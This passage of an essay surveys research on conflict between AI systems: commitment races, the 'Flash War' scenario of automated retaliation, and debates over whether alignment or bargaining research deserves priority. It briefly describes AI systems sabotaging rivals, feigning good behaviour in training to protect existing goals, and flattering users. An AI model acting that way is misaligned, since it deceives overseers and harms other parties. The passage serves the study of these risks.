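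This shifts the question from how AI systems will treat one another to how developers treat one another. Kosoy's objection is about a world where people have already solved single-single alignment, and competition may determine whether they ever do. Shulman considered competitive pressure the main reason that people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He expected competition to do most of its damage before there were any trustworthy systems to delegate to. On his view, agreements among companies and governments, like those they discussed in 2026, deserve more attention than the bargaining skills of future AI.

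### Commitments made too early

Even well-aligned systems could end up with bad outcomes if they make binding commitments before they are good at bargaining. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the victim to give in, and will usually give in to a credible threat itself. Whoever commits first can therefore get much more than whoever commits second. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head toward each other, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, unless both do it at once and crash.

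For example, suppose two systems each get 5 if they negotiate. If only one commits to a tough demand, it gets 9 and the other gives in and gets 1. If both commit without knowing about each other, they fight and each loses 20. A system that puts the chance that its rival has already committed at q expects

9(1 − q) − 20q

from committing and 5(1 − q) + q from waiting. It does better to commit if q is below 16 per cent. If both systems put the chance at 5 per cent, both commit, and they fight.

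Systems with accurate beliefs would fight much less often. If each system loses 20 in a clash, neither can gain by behaving differently when both commit 16 per cent of the time, and they clash in about 2.6 per cent of cases. If each lost 395, they would each commit only 1 per cent of the time and clash once in 10,000 cases. The danger is greatest when systems commit before they can judge what their rivals will do.

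Kokotajlo argues that aligned systems have an incentive to commit too early. All of them would benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others. They might therefore make their most important commitments while they are still less wise, at least about bargaining, than the people who built them.

Two systems can end up fighting even if both only want to resist bullies. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, each commits to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

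To see how these can differ, suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B 33, because each then gets two thirds of its maximum. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands 67 and B demands 50, which is 17 more than there is to divide. Each has then committed itself to fighting the other, which it considers a bully.

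One objection is that people seldom fight over such things, so AI systems needn't either. *The Commitment Races problem* argues in response that an AI system could make a devastating commitment by changing its code, and could prove it had done so more easily than a person could. Some systems might also be harder to retaliate against than any human. And people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them.

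Another objection is that any system capable enough to be dangerous would recognize the risk of making disastrous commitments. Kokotajlo hopes that capable systems would avoid the problem, but he isn't sure that a solution exists even in theory. He also doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is more confident that there is a good solution.

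Attempts to solve the problem have had mixed results. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent system could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The revised claim is only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

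A more concrete proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see what the others have chosen and withdraw. In the example, A and B would discover during the delay that together they were asking for 117 units out of 100. But a delay could start new races over who decides what when it ends, and it works only if the systems adopt it before they commit to anything else. People might therefore have to arrange the delay in advance, even if they leave the rest to AI.

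### Trusting a system too soon

People can also make early mistakes by trusting their AI systems with decisions they handle badly. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* includes a story called "Flash War", in which two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each country sets its system to retaliate with total destruction if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but a faulty system misinforms them and they have orders to retaliate, so the result is the same.

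Neither country wants this war, but it can start even if both systems are loyal. If each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each year and retaliation is automatic, the chance of war within 50 years is about 10 per cent. Better detectors would lower the risk, but Critch argues that the underlying problem is that the two countries deter each other with enormous threats and have no way to de-escalate.

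A participant in the discussion adapted this story into the case described earlier, in which leaders hand military decisions to loyal systems that bargain badly. The systems recommend hair-trigger commitments because they sincerely expect these to keep the peace, but the commitments lead to a war that moves too fast for people to intervene.

Shulman expected such powerful systems to forecast the danger. He also doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly, or that they would need to. He accepted that bargaining could still fail, but thought it would seldom fail without warning.

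The participant answered that leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Leaders might also choose not to take back control once a war had started, fearing that a pause would put them at a decisive disadvantage. The participant added that leaders may need earlier research on cooperation to judge whether a system bargains well. Researchers would have to build realistic simulated conflicts, develop tools for inspecting how systems reason about one another, and spend many hours using both.

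This is a good reply to the idea that people can delegate all of the work. An owner who asks an AI system to design a better negotiator has to decide whether to trust the result, and a system that is bad at bargaining may also be bad at judging bargainers. The owner needs good tests to make that decision, but not a complete theory of cooperation.

### How much of the work can wait?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, examine how systems trying to serve their overseers could end up in a conflict that the overseers wouldn't endorse on reflection. For this to happen, a system must either lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its overseers want from the bargain, for example how bad they think a war would be. It must also fail to prevent the conflict by asking them.

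A loyal system has strong reason to ask its overseers before it does something irreversible, which should prevent many conflicts. But asking can fail if the system has already locked in a bad way of bargaining, if it has unintentionally distorted its overseers' judgement, or if a catastrophe has left them unable to respond.

Credible commitments and shared information could prevent some of these conflicts, but Clifton and colleagues see two obstacles. Adopting technology that makes cooperation easier may be risky early in a contest between several powerful systems. For instance, a system that opens its code to inspection might reveal a weakness before its rival reveals anything. Proving a commitment or disclosing information may also require too much computation.

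They agree with Kosoy and Shulman that aligned assistants could do much of this research faster than people can now. They therefore recommend putting off questions that can safely wait and focusing on how to use the assistants well. One product would be a manual for overseers on how to keep a system from making bad commitments early on, perhaps by having it avoid some kinds of reasoning altogether.

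They also point out that delegation doesn't help if alignment fails. People might still be able to make misaligned systems less inclined to fight, which could prevent some of the worst outcomes. Suppose developers train several systems together and keep whichever scores highest. A system that would lose 10 to 12 can win by sabotage if that lowers its own score to 9 and its rival's to 8. Repeated selection like this could produce systems that like harming others. If developers instead reward each system for its own score, sabotage only lowers its reward from 10 to 9. Developers can make this change without knowing exactly what goals the systems will end up with, but they have to make it early, before a system learns to behave well in training merely to protect goals it already has.

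This analysis is theoretical, and Clifton and colleagues say the real disagreements are about how likely the various conflicts are and how much anyone can do about them. The analysis does show that Kosoy's objection covers only the case where alignment succeeds.

### Cheaper alignment or better bargaining?

What researchers should work on now depends partly on which problem can wait. Suppose a catastrophe requires both misaligned systems and failed coordination, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of occurring. The risk of catastrophe is then 25 per cent, and cutting either chance to 45 per cent lowers it to 22.5 per cent. On these assumptions, a researcher should choose whichever problem an extra person can do more about.

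Critch thought this was bargaining, because technology companies already have their own reasons to work on alignment, and he said he would change his mind if they stopped trying. He recommended research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, on ways for AI to combine many people's preferences, and on fairness and transparency. He meant this for newcomers who would otherwise work on making AI more capable, and didn't want existing alignment researchers to switch fields. He argued that how systems interact will influence what their owners ask them to do.

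Christiano replied that few people were yet working on alignment and that research fields are hard to expand quickly, so people trained early are valuable, especially if AI advances fast. He also doubted that commercial incentives would make systems safe enough, and was sceptical of most of the technical work on coordination that Critch favoured.

Critch and Christiano have each been partly right since then. Companies have built automated tools to find and reduce misbehavior, which fits Critch's argument. But customers still rate moderately flattering models highly, which supports Christiano's doubt that commercial demand is enough. Critch also predicted in 2021 that researchers concerned with catastrophic risk would neglect bargaining among AI systems for another three to five years. The recent experiments with contracts and promises suggest that the topic is less neglected now, which slightly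 weakens his case for having the next researcher work on it.

If Kosoy and Christiano are right, most technical effort should go into making alignment cheaper and more reliable, because aligned systems can then help solve the remaining problems. Shulman's view supports the same priority, but it also makes agreements among developers an urgent task for people who work on policy. If Critch is right, more researchers should study how companies, countries and their AI systems can reach agreements, even while alignment remains unsolved. Critch accepted that progress on alignment and progress on cooperation would complement each other.

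Some work on bargaining is worth doing now on either view. Researchers can develop tests of whether a system bargains well enough to be trusted, and ways to keep its early commitments reversible. The harder question of how to divide the gains fairly can wait for better AI advisers, as long as no system has bound itself to an answer by then.
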